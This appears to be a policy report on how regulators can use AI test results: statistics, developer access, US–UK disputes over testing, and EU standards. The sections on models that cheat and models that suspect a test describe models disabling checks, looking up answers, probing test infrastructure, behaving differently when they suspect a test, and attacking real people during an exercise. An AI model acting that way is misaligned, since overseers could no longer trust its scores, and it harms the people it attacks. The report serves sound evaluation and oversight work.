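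False alarms raise the measured failure rate, and when failures are rare they can distort it more than missed failures do. If the same grader also flags one harmless answer in a hundred, the assistant with the true failure rate of 1.25% will appear to fail about 2% of the time. A testing body can correct for both errors if it has measured them, so it should publish the grader's error rates with the score.

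### What 300 cases can show

Suppose now that the grader is perfect and the assistant gives no dangerous advice in 300 independent cases. The true rate of dangerous advice could still be above zero. If it were exactly 1%, the chance of 300 safe answers in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%, and a higher rate would make that result even less likely. The 95% upper bound is therefore about 1%, just low enough for the supplier to pass. As a rule of thumb, when there are no failures, the 95% upper bound is three divided by the number of cases.

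If the assistant fails three times in 300, the observed failure rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. The true rate could be a fifth of the 1% limit or almost three times the limit. A regulator who saw only the 1% figure would greatly overestimate how precisely the test had measured the failure rate.

These calculations assume that the test cases are independent. A tester short of material might write 30 situations and have a model rephrase each one ten ways. If the ten versions of each situation always succeed or fail together, the test has 30 independent cases, and a perfect score shows only that the true failure rate is below about 9.5%.

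A small test can also be unfair to the supplier. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has a 78% chance of failing a test that allows no failures in 300 cases. With 3,000 cases, the regulator could allow up to 20 failures and still be 95% confident that the true failure rate was under 1%. The same assistant would then pass about 92% of the time. The larger test mostly benefits good suppliers, which is an argument for making the industry pay for it.

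The regulator must also limit retakes. An assistant with a true rate of exactly 1% passes the 300-case test about one time in twenty by luck. A supplier that kept retaking it with fresh cases, without improving the assistant, would have about an even chance of passing within 14 attempts.

A regulator can respond to a failed test with further testing before it considers a ban. In a pilot, AISI arranged its tests in tiers. Automated tests took a few days, or up to two weeks with checking and reporting. Worrying results led to more intensive work, which could take several weeks if it included expert attacks or studies with human volunteers. An energy regulator could similarly respond to a failed 300-case test by ordering one with 3,000 cases. It would have to decide whether customers could keep using the assistant in the meantime, and it would need more than the test result to do so.

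Finally, a failure rate per conversation can sound safer than it is. A large supplier might have 100 conversations about hazards in a morning. If each has an independent 1% chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one that morning is about 63%.

### Why measurement cannot set the threshold

A testing body can tell the regulator that the assistant's failure rate is probably between 0.2% and 2.9%, but further testing cannot settle whether 1% is acceptable. If the supplier has 50,000 hazard conversations a year, a 1% limit permits up to 500 dangerous answers. Whether that is too many depends on how bad the accidents are, who suffers them, and what would happen without the assistant.

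Testers could partly measure the last of these by putting the same 300 cases to the supplier's call-centre staff. If the staff gave dangerous advice 3% of the time, withdrawing an assistant that did so 1.5% of the time would send customers to a worse adviser. But people may reasonably want a stricter standard for a machine that makes the same mistake in thousands of homes, or for a company that has saved money by cutting its staff. These are disagreements about values, and an official who has to answer to Parliament and the courts should settle them.

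Testing bodies can identify which thresholds are possible to check. Showing that a failure rate is below 0.01%, for example, takes about 30,000 independent cases without a failure. They can also identify the point at which a danger changes in kind. AISI, for instance, has looked for capabilities that would remove an obstacle now holding attackers back. In the same account, AISI says that governments have a significant role in defining thresholds for unacceptable outcomes. An institute that chose the threshold itself would in practice be making law, whether the threshold later took effect through a statute, a standard or guidance.

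### Capability tests and product tests

Government institutes publish few results that would help with the gas assistant. They mostly measure whether general models have dangerous capabilities, while a sector regulator needs the error rate of one product in use. Face recognition, where testers have long measured error rates, is an exception.

The law widens the gap because most legal duties concern how AI is used, while most government testing examines the model itself. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, duties fall mainly on those who deploy or buy AI, on platforms and on firms already under supervision. Prohibitions concern what somebody does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do.

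The two kinds of test need different conditions. AISI tested seven models in 122 runs on two simulated networks in the cyber evaluation that led to its incident last summer. It deliberately gave the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters, which normally block dangerous requests. Those conditions are sensible for testing what a capable attacker could do, but they would be wrong for the gas assistant, because its customers use it with the filters on.

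Ten attempts were enough for a warning about Mythos Preview, but if the gas assistant answered ten times without a failure, that would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

Institutes can test something closer to a product. In work published in 2024, AISI had a language model play the user's friend, as some apps do, and give career advice to invented teenagers. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it did so 13% of the time and usually suggested becoming a historian. A regulator of careers services could learn from this test because it imitates a real use and measures career recommendations, which affect people's earnings. The regulator would still have to repeat the test on the actual apps, whose instructions and filters might reduce the bias or make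 it worse.

### One AISI result, read by a regulator

AISI's latest large result shows what a sector regulator can learn from a capability test. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports on the institute's hardest simulated network so far. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than "The Last Ones", the weakly defended network that Claude Mythos Preview took over in April, and AISI did not plant a way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in during every run they completed. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test.

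An energy or banking regulator could conclude that some software can now break into a better-defended network without human help, and can find weaknesses that the network's designers did not know about. This is a real advance on the evidence from April, when AISI would not say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. The regulator could reasonably tell firms to stop assuming that only skilled human teams can carry out such an attack. It could also ask them how they would cope if somebody obtained such a model without its safeguards.

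AISI tested these models without the safeguards that the public versions have, so the regulator could not conclude that the public versions will attack anyone on request. The result also does not give the chance that a particular bank or gas network would be compromised, because no firm's network is identical to Zero Energy. The regulator would also be wrong to clear GPT-5.6 Sol, because its failure in this set-up does not show that it would fail in others.

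If a result covers "every completed run", the regulator should also ask how many runs stopped early and why, because a run that stopped when the model got stuck is closer to a failure than one that stopped when a server crashed. The number of runs matters too, since ten successes out of ten would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%.

The result is also no evidence that a gas assistant built on GPT-6 Astra gives safe advice, or that it doesn't.

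### Models that cheat

All of this assumes that a model that gets the right result did the task. NIST says that an evaluation's tasks and scoring must capture what the evaluator intended and be hard for the model to game. This is hardest with agents because they can write and run code or search the internet, which gives them many unintended ways to succeed.

Hamin and Edelman, researchers at the American centre then called CAISI, built an AI tool to search transcripts of the centre's past evaluations for cheating. In a write-up from late 2025, they define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers have implemented it, and they sort it into two types. In *solution contamination*, the model gets information that gives away the answer. In *grader gaming*, it finds a flaw in the automatic scoring.

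| Benchmark | How models cheated | Share of runs that succeeded by cheating (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, a set of hacking exercises | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled the checks that the repair had to pass | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, in CAISI's internal version | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the intended weakness | 4.8% |

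Most of these shares are too small to change a comparison between two models. They would matter more under a 1% threshold, where 0.3% is nearly a third of the allowance. A share of 4.8% is large for almost any purpose. The direction of the error also depends on the test, because cheating on a hacking test makes a model look more dangerous than it is, while cheating on a safety test would make a product look safer.

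AISI counted all cheating attempts, including failed ones, and got higher figures. Across 475 runs for each of five models, attempted cheating ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, also by AISI, concludes that how a developer trains a model has a substantial effect on cheating. In one case, AISI had set up a task wrongly, making it impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure, and set off a security alert.

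Asking the models about their cheating afterwards did not help much, because they described it as wrong less than half the time. They also often did not mention it in their written reasoning.

Hamin and Edelman recommend reviewing transcripts, closing loopholes, giving models clear rules, and agreeing on which tools a model may use for each benchmark. The review has to be thorough because CAISI warns that spot checks may miss infrequent cheating. If a model cheats in 0.3% of runs, a reviewer who reads 50 transcripts at random has an 86% chance of finding no cheating. AI tools can read every transcript, but they also miss some cheating, and AISI treats the rates from its own monitoring tool as lower bounds. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand for its published capability results and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in those results.

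Closing the loopholes that let a model cheat can make a test less valid. Cutting off the internet stops a model from looking up answers, but real attackers have internet access, so AISI left it on. Manual checking also takes time that a tester may not have before a product launch. Cheating can invalidate an evaluation, and AISI notes that cheating significantly affected a test of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent evaluator.

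### Leaked questions

A model can also do well because it has seen the questions before. Developers train models on text from the internet, which may include the questions and answers of any public benchmark. A developer might also train on them deliberately. The gas supplier could create the same problem without meaning to cheat, by adding the regulator's published examples to the assistant's instructions. The assistant would then handle those examples well but might do no better on anything else.

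The usual remedy is to keep the scored questions private. AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential for this reason, and it separates the tasks it uses to draw out a model's best performance from those it uses for the final score. The energy regulator could publish the marking guide and some sample conversations, keep the scored ones secret, and replace them after each use. Secrecy creates a problem when failing has legal consequences, because a supplier will want to see the questions before it accepts the result. An independent expert could inspect them on the supplier's behalf.

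Keeping a test's questions private does not fix a test that measures the wrong thing. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with six developers, 51 groups of customers and 13 benchmarks, and compared benchmark scores with customer satisfaction. Switching from public to private questions narrowed the gap between scores and satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few, depending on whether the private questions shifted credit towards or away from what customers needed. The simulation relies on many hand-set assumptions, and Dave and colleagues offer it as a source of hypotheses rather than predictions. Still, the same problem is easy to imagine in the gas case, where a secret test made up mostly of billing questions would not help prevent explosions, even though it would be impossible to memorise.

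### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would otherwise. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that in 96% of cases in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. That figure comes from a single test and does not show whether the model behaved differently as a result.

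It is much less clear how far suspicion changes behaviour. In its own audit, Anthropic had a judge score transcripts for signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting this shape a real choice. Some of these signs came from inside the model. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts reached the level that counts as a clear link, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic hardly estimates the direction or the size of the effect. A regulator would need both to correct a score. If the gas assistant fails 0.5% of the time in tests, its failure rate with customers might be the same or several times higher. Reading the model's reasoning only partly solves this, because Anthropic said the earlier Mythos 5 did not always put such awareness into words.

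Dismissing a failed test because the model suspected it was a test can be a worse mistake than trusting a pass despite the same suspicion. During AISI's incident in July, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test through software they relied on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulations of the incident, the model often decided for invalid reasons that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real. A developer should not be able to explain away a failed test by saying that the model knew it was being tested, although suspicion of a test is a good reason to give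 less weight to a pass.

Testers can make their cases more realistic. The gas supplier can do this better than an institute that has to invent a company network, because it can replay real conversations through the real product. Testers can also run the same cases with and without hints that a test is under way. The difference in failure rates gives a direct estimate of the hints' effect, but it won't reveal much if the model treats both versions as likely tests.

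The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that control should rest mainly on staged release, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation, because tests before release may not be realistic enough. Monitoring would also catch tricks that nobody anticipated. CAISI similarly says that an agent may resist every known attack that hides instructions in material it reads and still fail against a new one, so the tests have to adapt.

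For the gas assistant, that would mean sampling real hazard conversations every month and having engineers mark them. But if the engineers found no dangerous advice in a month's sample of 300, the upper bound on the rate of such advice would again be about 1%. And by the time an engineer finds a bad answer, the customer may already have acted on it.

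## Getting access to models and passing on the results

A gas supplier can give its regulator access to the AI assistant it runs and the records of the assistant's conversations. A body that tests general models relies on a handful of developers, most of them American, for access. It usually wants to test a model before customers get it, which is known as *pre-deployment testing*. How much the testers can find depends on what the developer gives them, and their findings are of little use unless somebody with power over firms is allowed to read them.

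### What testers need from a developer

Testers need an early version of the model before launch, because criminals may already have the model by the time a later warning reaches banks and hospitals. The developer can also fix faults more easily before launch. But the released version may be more capable than the one they tested, just as the later version of Mythos Preview outperformed the earlier one. Testers therefore need to know about later changes and may have to test again.

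Testers also need a version of the model with its safeguards reduced. When a public model refuses to write attack code, they can't tell from the refusal alone whether it is unable to write the code or its safeguards are stopping it. The difference matters if someone later gets round the safeguards or steals the model. Testers need the ordinary version as well, to check whether the safeguards work.

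The time available limits how deep the testing can go, because work such as expert attacks can add several weeks to the automated tests. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary 30-day review window for American agencies, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Thirty days is enough for the automated tests and perhaps one deeper study, but probably not for fixing problems and retesting the model. A second country that has to wait for the first to finish may have no time to test before launch.

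Testers may misread their results without documentation from the developer. They need to know what has changed since the last version, which tools the model can use, what the developer's own tests found, and whether the training data included the test questions. Otherwise they might mistake a memorised answer for a skill, or spend time rediscovering a fault the developer already knew about.

Finally, testers need permission to report what they find. An agreement might let them tell only the developer, or it might also let them tell the rest of government, named regulators or the public. If they can tell only the developer, they may find a serious danger to hospitals and still be unable to warn the authority that supervises hospitals.

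### Agreement, purchase or legal order

A government can get these things in three ways.

| Route | Why the developer complies | What testers can get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | It wants help finding faults, and good relations with the government | Whatever both sides accept, including unreleased models without safeguards | The developer can stop, or its own government can ask it to |
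| Purchase condition | It wants the contract | Whatever the contract lists, for the product on sale | The seller can walk away, and models that the government isn't buying stay out of reach |
| Legal order | It faces a penalty or cannot sell | Whatever the law lists | The law may not reach a foreign developer, and disputes take time |

AISI tests models by agreement, but purchase conditions are better suited to product testing. A health ministry buying an assistant for its hospitals could require a test copy, a list of the supplier's changes, and the right to show results to the medical regulator. Edwards reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026) that the American testing centre has partnered with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to work out how to evaluate AI systems. Purchase conditions would be of little help with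 an unreleased model that the government does not plan to buy.

The EU can legally demand access to general-purpose models, and medical regulators have long demanded evidence about products. Makers of AI medical devices must satisfy the FDA before they can sell them, and the agency publishes summaries of its decisions. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and rates the FDA's accountability as strong, partly because the agency can also order recalls. The ratings are one researcher's judgement. Most of the roughly 1,250 devices the FDA had authorised by early 2025 were narrow systems rather than general models, and its reviewers could still assess their performance.

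### The American agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first developers to sign testing agreements with the American centre, in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed on 5 May 2026. The centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit directives from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the administration's AI Action Plan. It had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

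The agreements cover most of what testers need. Government staff can test models before and after release. Developers may supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, and Edwards reports that they often do. Testing can take place in classified settings, where evaluators can use secret knowledge about weapons or hacking methods.

Evaluators from across government can take part through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. When the government set it up in November 2024, its members came from the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research. These agencies have experts on nuclear weapons, hacking and disease, but the initial members did not include the FDA or the banking supervisors.

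Digital Policy Alert and Edwards describe the agencies in TRAINS and the developers as learning from the tests. Developers are included because one aim of sharing information is to encourage voluntary improvements to products. Neither source names a sector regulator that receives the results. A banking supervisor may still hear of a finding through an informal call or a classified briefing, but the published terms don't entitle it to either, so it cannot plan its supervision around the results.

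The centre is also making less of its work public. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, Congress began asking in August why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. Regulators outside TRAINS could at least read those reports while they were being published.

The rules for the newer 30-day reviews are secret too. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration finished its voluntary testing framework by its 1 August deadline, but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The non-profit group Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act. By mid-September the government had released 132 pages of records, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according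 to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The administration later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Government testers have good reasons to keep test questions and attack methods secret, but it is less clear why they should not tell regulators which dangers the tests cover or who judges the results. Without this information, a bank supervisor who hears that a model has been through federal review cannot tell whether anyone assessed the risk to banks.

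### The White House and the British tests

At the start of September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to a group of American organisations but did not give it to AISI. Jones reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026) that this was the first time the company had bypassed the British institute before a release. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. The Cabinet Office said only that AISI continued to work closely with companies, including Anthropic. The news raised fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier AI, as Ruberry reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

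On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a senior American official said that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. The official added, "Because they're American companies".

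The policy may have been less consistent than that. Jones reports that AISI tested OpenAI's Astra model the same week Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1, although the American review of Astra may have finished by then.

The security argument has some force for a model like Mythos 5.1. Whoever has it first can find weaknesses in widely used software, and a government would want its own systems patched before others can look for them. The argument is weaker for the models launched on 22 September. Once customers could use them, withholding them from an ally's testers did very little for security, except perhaps in the case of versions without safeguards.

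Accounts differ on how firm the request was. Stan writes that the White House asked the companies to stop sharing, while Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that it ordered them to stop and that this led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. The difference may not have mattered much to the companies. The administration had banned exports of the previous generation of Mythos over the summer, so developers had good reason to take even a request seriously.

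On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision after Narayan, the British AI minister, lobbied privately. AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately answered Reuters' questions, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

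Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access, the time between the two newspaper reports. By then AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 for about five weeks. It could presumably have tried the public models of 22 September like any other customer, but only after launch and with their safeguards on. It could not get Mythos 5.1 that way because the model wasn't on general sale.

Access seems to have recovered, because AISI has since tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. But neither Butcher nor The Straits Times describes any terms that would prevent another interruption. A British regulator that based a yearly decision on AISI's pre-deployment tests would need a plan for a year without them.

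### Who directs the American centre

The day after the Telegraph's report, a second story raised doubts about the American testers. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing a report by The Information, said the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre, CAISSI, to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both to help manage the centre. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had made it necessary to bring the centre's leaders closer to White House decision-making on AI.

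On 8 November the Associated Press described what may be the same change in looser terms. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously, said that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that this would politicise decisions on matters from cybersecurity to bioweapons, and that somebody might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the President could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

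CAISI could use more money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now the centre's acting director.

The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI. It said in a statement that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned his science advisers to write a report on risks, and would keep the United States in the lead.

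Cairncross's office asked developers to withhold models from Britain and sent the letter refusing to release documents about the testing framework. If it also directs the testers, the same officials can influence what the centre tests, who else may test it and what the public learns. An informal arrangement makes this influence harder to check, because outsiders cannot see which instructions the staff received. The critics were describing a risk, though, and the move does not prove that anyone has changed a result. The centre was also never independent of the government, since it belongs to the Commerce Department.

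A regulator that uses CAISI's work could protect itself by asking for the testers' original findings and a record of later changes. It would also help if the centre published its method before each test and its results by a fixed date, so that a missing report would at least be noticeable.

### Getting a finding to a regulator

A testing body can find it hard to pass on its findings even when it is willing to. Suppose testers discover, three weeks before a model's launch, that it can break into software many hospitals use to order medicines.

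The agreement with the developer may treat everything about an unreleased model as a trade secret, so the testers would need the company's consent before warning the health regulator. This is much easier to settle when signing the agreement than three weeks before a launch. The agreement could name the regulators who may receive urgent findings, on condition that they protect the company's secrets.

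Part of the finding may be classified, perhaps because the testers used an attack method they learned from an intelligence agency. If nobody at the health regulator has a security clearance, the regulator cannot read that part. Clearing two or three people would solve only part of the problem, because they still couldn't explain to a hospital why it must disconnect a system. Intelligence agencies often write a separate version that leaves out sources and methods. The testers could do the same, stating which software is vulnerable and what hospitals should do without describing the steps of the attack.

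The easiest mistake is to remove so much detail that the warning is useless. A warning that "advanced AI increases cyber risk in healthcare" would keep secrets safe and avoid offending developers, but a regulator could do almost nothing with it. To act, the regulator needs the name of the software, the versions affected and a date. A specific warning is more dangerous if it leaks, so the testers might send it first to the software's maker and the regulator, and to hospitals once a fix is available.

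Private auditors' findings may not reach a regulator. On 29 September six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord with the White House that calls for an outside auditor or evaluator to check their controls. Under the accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

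Testing bodies and regulators can settle much of this beforehand in a written agreement. The agreement should specify who may request a test, how quickly testers must pass on a serious finding, who may read it, and whether the regulator may quote it to a firm. It should also cover what regulators share with testers. Regulators receive incident reports and know which products their industries use, and testers need both to choose realistic tests. In October the British government was preparing amendments that would tighten critical infrastructure operators' duty to report AI-related security breaches, according to Butcher. AISI would benefit if the authorities receiving those reports could share them with it.

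Shared tools help too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI's free testing software, Inspect, is already used by several other national institutes and by independent evaluators. A regulator with a few technical staff could use it to rerun an unclassified test on a product in its own field. CAISI has also worked with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. Such methods might one day let a regulator check a result without seeing the developer's secrets.

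### What the report to the regulator should contain

A regulator does not need every transcript, but it does need enough to decide whether a finding applies to the firms it oversees. At a minimum, the report should give:

- the exact version of the model, the dates of the test, and any known differences from the version on sale
- which safeguards were on, and what tools, internet access and budget the model had
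- what the testers tried to find out, and which related dangers they did not test
- the number of attempts, successes and runs that stopped early, with the uncertainty in the result
- whether the testers checked for cheating, and what they found
- which kinds of firm or product the finding could affect, and what an attacker or customer would need for the harm to occur
- what the developer has done about it, and whether anyone has tested the repair
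- who may see the report, and whether the regulator may rely on it in a letter or an order
- any changes that the developer or another part of government asked for, and who approved them
- a date for reviewing the finding, and the name of someone who can answer questions

Most of this fits on two or three pages. If secrecy prevents the testers from including an item, they should say that something is missing. Otherwise, if the results don't mention biological risks, for example, a regulator might assume that the testers looked and found nothing.

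### Candour and compulsion

Supporters of voluntary access object that making it compulsory could lead developers to share less. A law can list the models and documents that a developer must hand over, but some of the most useful information would not be on any list. An engineer might mention that the model behaved oddly late in training, or suggest a tool that makes the model much better at hacking. If the conversation could lead to a fine, the engineer will probably ask a lawyer first. The company might also avoid running a test because it would have to hand over the result.

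This is a real drawback, but it can be reduced. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential scheme run by NASA, which removes names before passing on the lessons. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise a pilot for an unintentional violation reported within ten days. A law on AI could similarly bar regulators from using volunteered information to fine a developer, while leaving them free to stop a dangerous product. The law would still require developers to provide the basics, such as an early version of the model, a version without safeguards, and the main documents. Developers could volunteer the rest, as they do now.

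The events of September also weaken the case for relying on developers' goodwill. A developer can be willing to work with AISI and still stop when its own government asks. A legal duty would give the company a reason to refuse such a request, or at least to ask the US and UK governments to settle the matter between themselves.

It is less certain whether a British law would have got AISI access to the models. If the duty applied to models on sale in Britain, Anthropic would have had to either submit Opus 5.5 or withhold it from British customers. The duty would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which was available only to American organisations.

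## Giving a test legal effect

A test result affects a firm's duties only if a law, a contract or an authority attaches consequences to it. How they do so also determines who has to prove what in a dispute.

### Six routes

Suppose a national institute has published the 300-case test of the hypothetical gas supplier's assistant as a technical standard. Legislators, regulators and buyers could use it in six ways besides supervisory guidance.

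The most direct way to give a test legal effect is *incorporation by reference*, which makes an outside document binding by naming it in a law or regulation. If the energy regulator's rules named the gas test, every supplier's assistant would have to pass it. The regulator would only need to prove that an assistant had failed, and the supplier could not argue in defence that the assistant was safe for other reasons. The FDA's quality rules for medical devices, including those that use AI, have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485 in this way since February 2026. Rules written specifically for AI tend to be looser. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure to write a risk-management policy that considers a recognised framework, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023 to finding, measuring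 and managing AI risks. An operator can consider the framework and then depart from it.

Under a *presumption of conformity*, the law sets a general duty, and authorities must assume that anyone who follows a cited standard meets that duty. If a supplier passed the gas test, the regulator would have to prove that its assistant was unsafe. A supplier that ignored the test could still comply with the law but would have to show that it did. The EU's AI Act works this way.

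A firm can also rely on a *code of practice*, a set of voluntary commitments, as evidence that it complies with the law. The firm has to show that it kept the commitments, and the authority can still decide that keeping them was not enough. The EU has such a code for general-purpose models.

A *safe harbour* protects a firm that can show it followed a named framework. The authority must first prove a violation, and the firm must then prove that it qualifies. Texas has adopted a version of this.

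A legislature may instead impose a *duty to explain*, which requires the firm to publish the standards it follows and explain how it applies them. The gas supplier could choose a different test, as long as it described that test honestly. The authority would have to prove that the supplier had published nothing, misled people or, under some laws, broken its own published policy. California's SB 53 is the leading AI example.

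Finally, a buyer can set a *purchase condition*. If a city bought gas services only from suppliers whose assistants had passed the test, each bidder would have to prove that its assistant had passed before getting the contract. The city could choose another supplier without having to prove anything. Japan's government uses purchasing rules to influence AI suppliers.

| Route | Force | Speed | Updating | Who controls the content |
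|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation by reference | Binding on every firm covered | As slow as the law or rule that names the document | Usually needs a new rule for a new edition | An outside body writes it, and a legislature or regulator adopts it |
| Presumption of conformity | Optional, but costly to do without | Slow: about 41 months from request to the first AI standard | Needs a new citation | Private standards bodies, with a check by the Commission |
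| Code of practice | Persuasive evidence | About nine months for the EU's code | Possible without new legislation | Experts whom the Commission appoints |
| Safe harbour | A benefit for firms that follow the framework | Immediate, if the framework already exists | Automatic, if the law names the latest version | The framework's author |
| Duty to explain | Binding on disclosure, and sometimes on the firm's own promises | Fast | The firm revises its own document | Mostly the firm |
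| Purchase condition | Strong for sellers to that buyer, none for others | As fast as the next tender | Possible at each tender | The buyer |

The stronger routes need a more precise document. A court can decide whether an assistant failed more than 1% of 300 cases, but it would struggle to decide whether a company had "considered" a framework well enough. A general framework is available long before a good test is, so a legislature in a hurry will tend to use the weaker routes.

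### How a European standard gets its force

The EU modelled the AI Act on its product safety rules and not on its earlier digital laws, according to *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*. Since 1985, EU product laws have set out essential requirements and left the technical details to *harmonised standards*, which are European standards written at the Commission's request. For AI, the process has five steps:

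1. The Commission sends a formal request listing the subjects it wants the standards to cover.
2. Two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, draft the standards through a joint committee called JTC 21. National standards bodies appoint its experts.
3. The organisations open each draft to public comment, and the national bodies vote on it.
4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and the request.
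5. If satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

Only the fifth step creates the presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the burden is then on public authorities to disprove conformity. The Commission's revised request limits the presumption to the legal requirements covered by the cited standard, or by the cited part of it. An annex to each standard matches its clauses to those requirements.

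It could be difficult for a government institute's test to pass the European Commission's checks. Replying to an inquiry that the European Ombudsman opened in September 2025, the Commission said it would check that a standard leaves no room for arbitrary choices and that its tests are reproducible and give objectively verifiable results. Secret test questions would be a further obstacle, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public has a right to see standards that have legal effect. A standard could perhaps set out only the procedure and leave the questions with a laboratory.

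### Two missed deadlines and one standard

The Commission made its first request in May 2023, before the EU adopted the Act, so the experts began work on standards for an unfinished law. It set a deadline of April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. In June 2025 it revised the request and extended the deadline to August, and they missed that too, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026.

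One difficulty was that the Commission could not simply adopt existing international standards. It considered ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, but rejected it because its idea of risk and its overall aim differed from those of the Act. A company could manage the risks to its own goals well and still treat job applicants unfairly. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and, the Commission told the Ombudsman, found problems with their level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together. That October, CEN and CENELEC gave the most delayed drafts to small groups of experts and allowed publication without a separate final vote.

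The first standard, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. It covers the quality management system that a provider of high-risk AI must have, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) describes the standard as turning legal requirements into practical processes that others can verify. Digital Policy Alert records that the Commission cited the standard on 14 October. The other standards were still in development later that month.

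EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work. An auditor could use it to check whether a company has a procedure for testing its hiring software, but the software might still reject good candidates. The Commission also requested standards on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, where a testing body's methods would matter most. None of those has been cited, so passing an accuracy test does not yet give an AI system's provider a presumption of conformity under the Act.

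### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, the European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force. It delayed the start to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, it delayed the start by a year to 2 August 2028.

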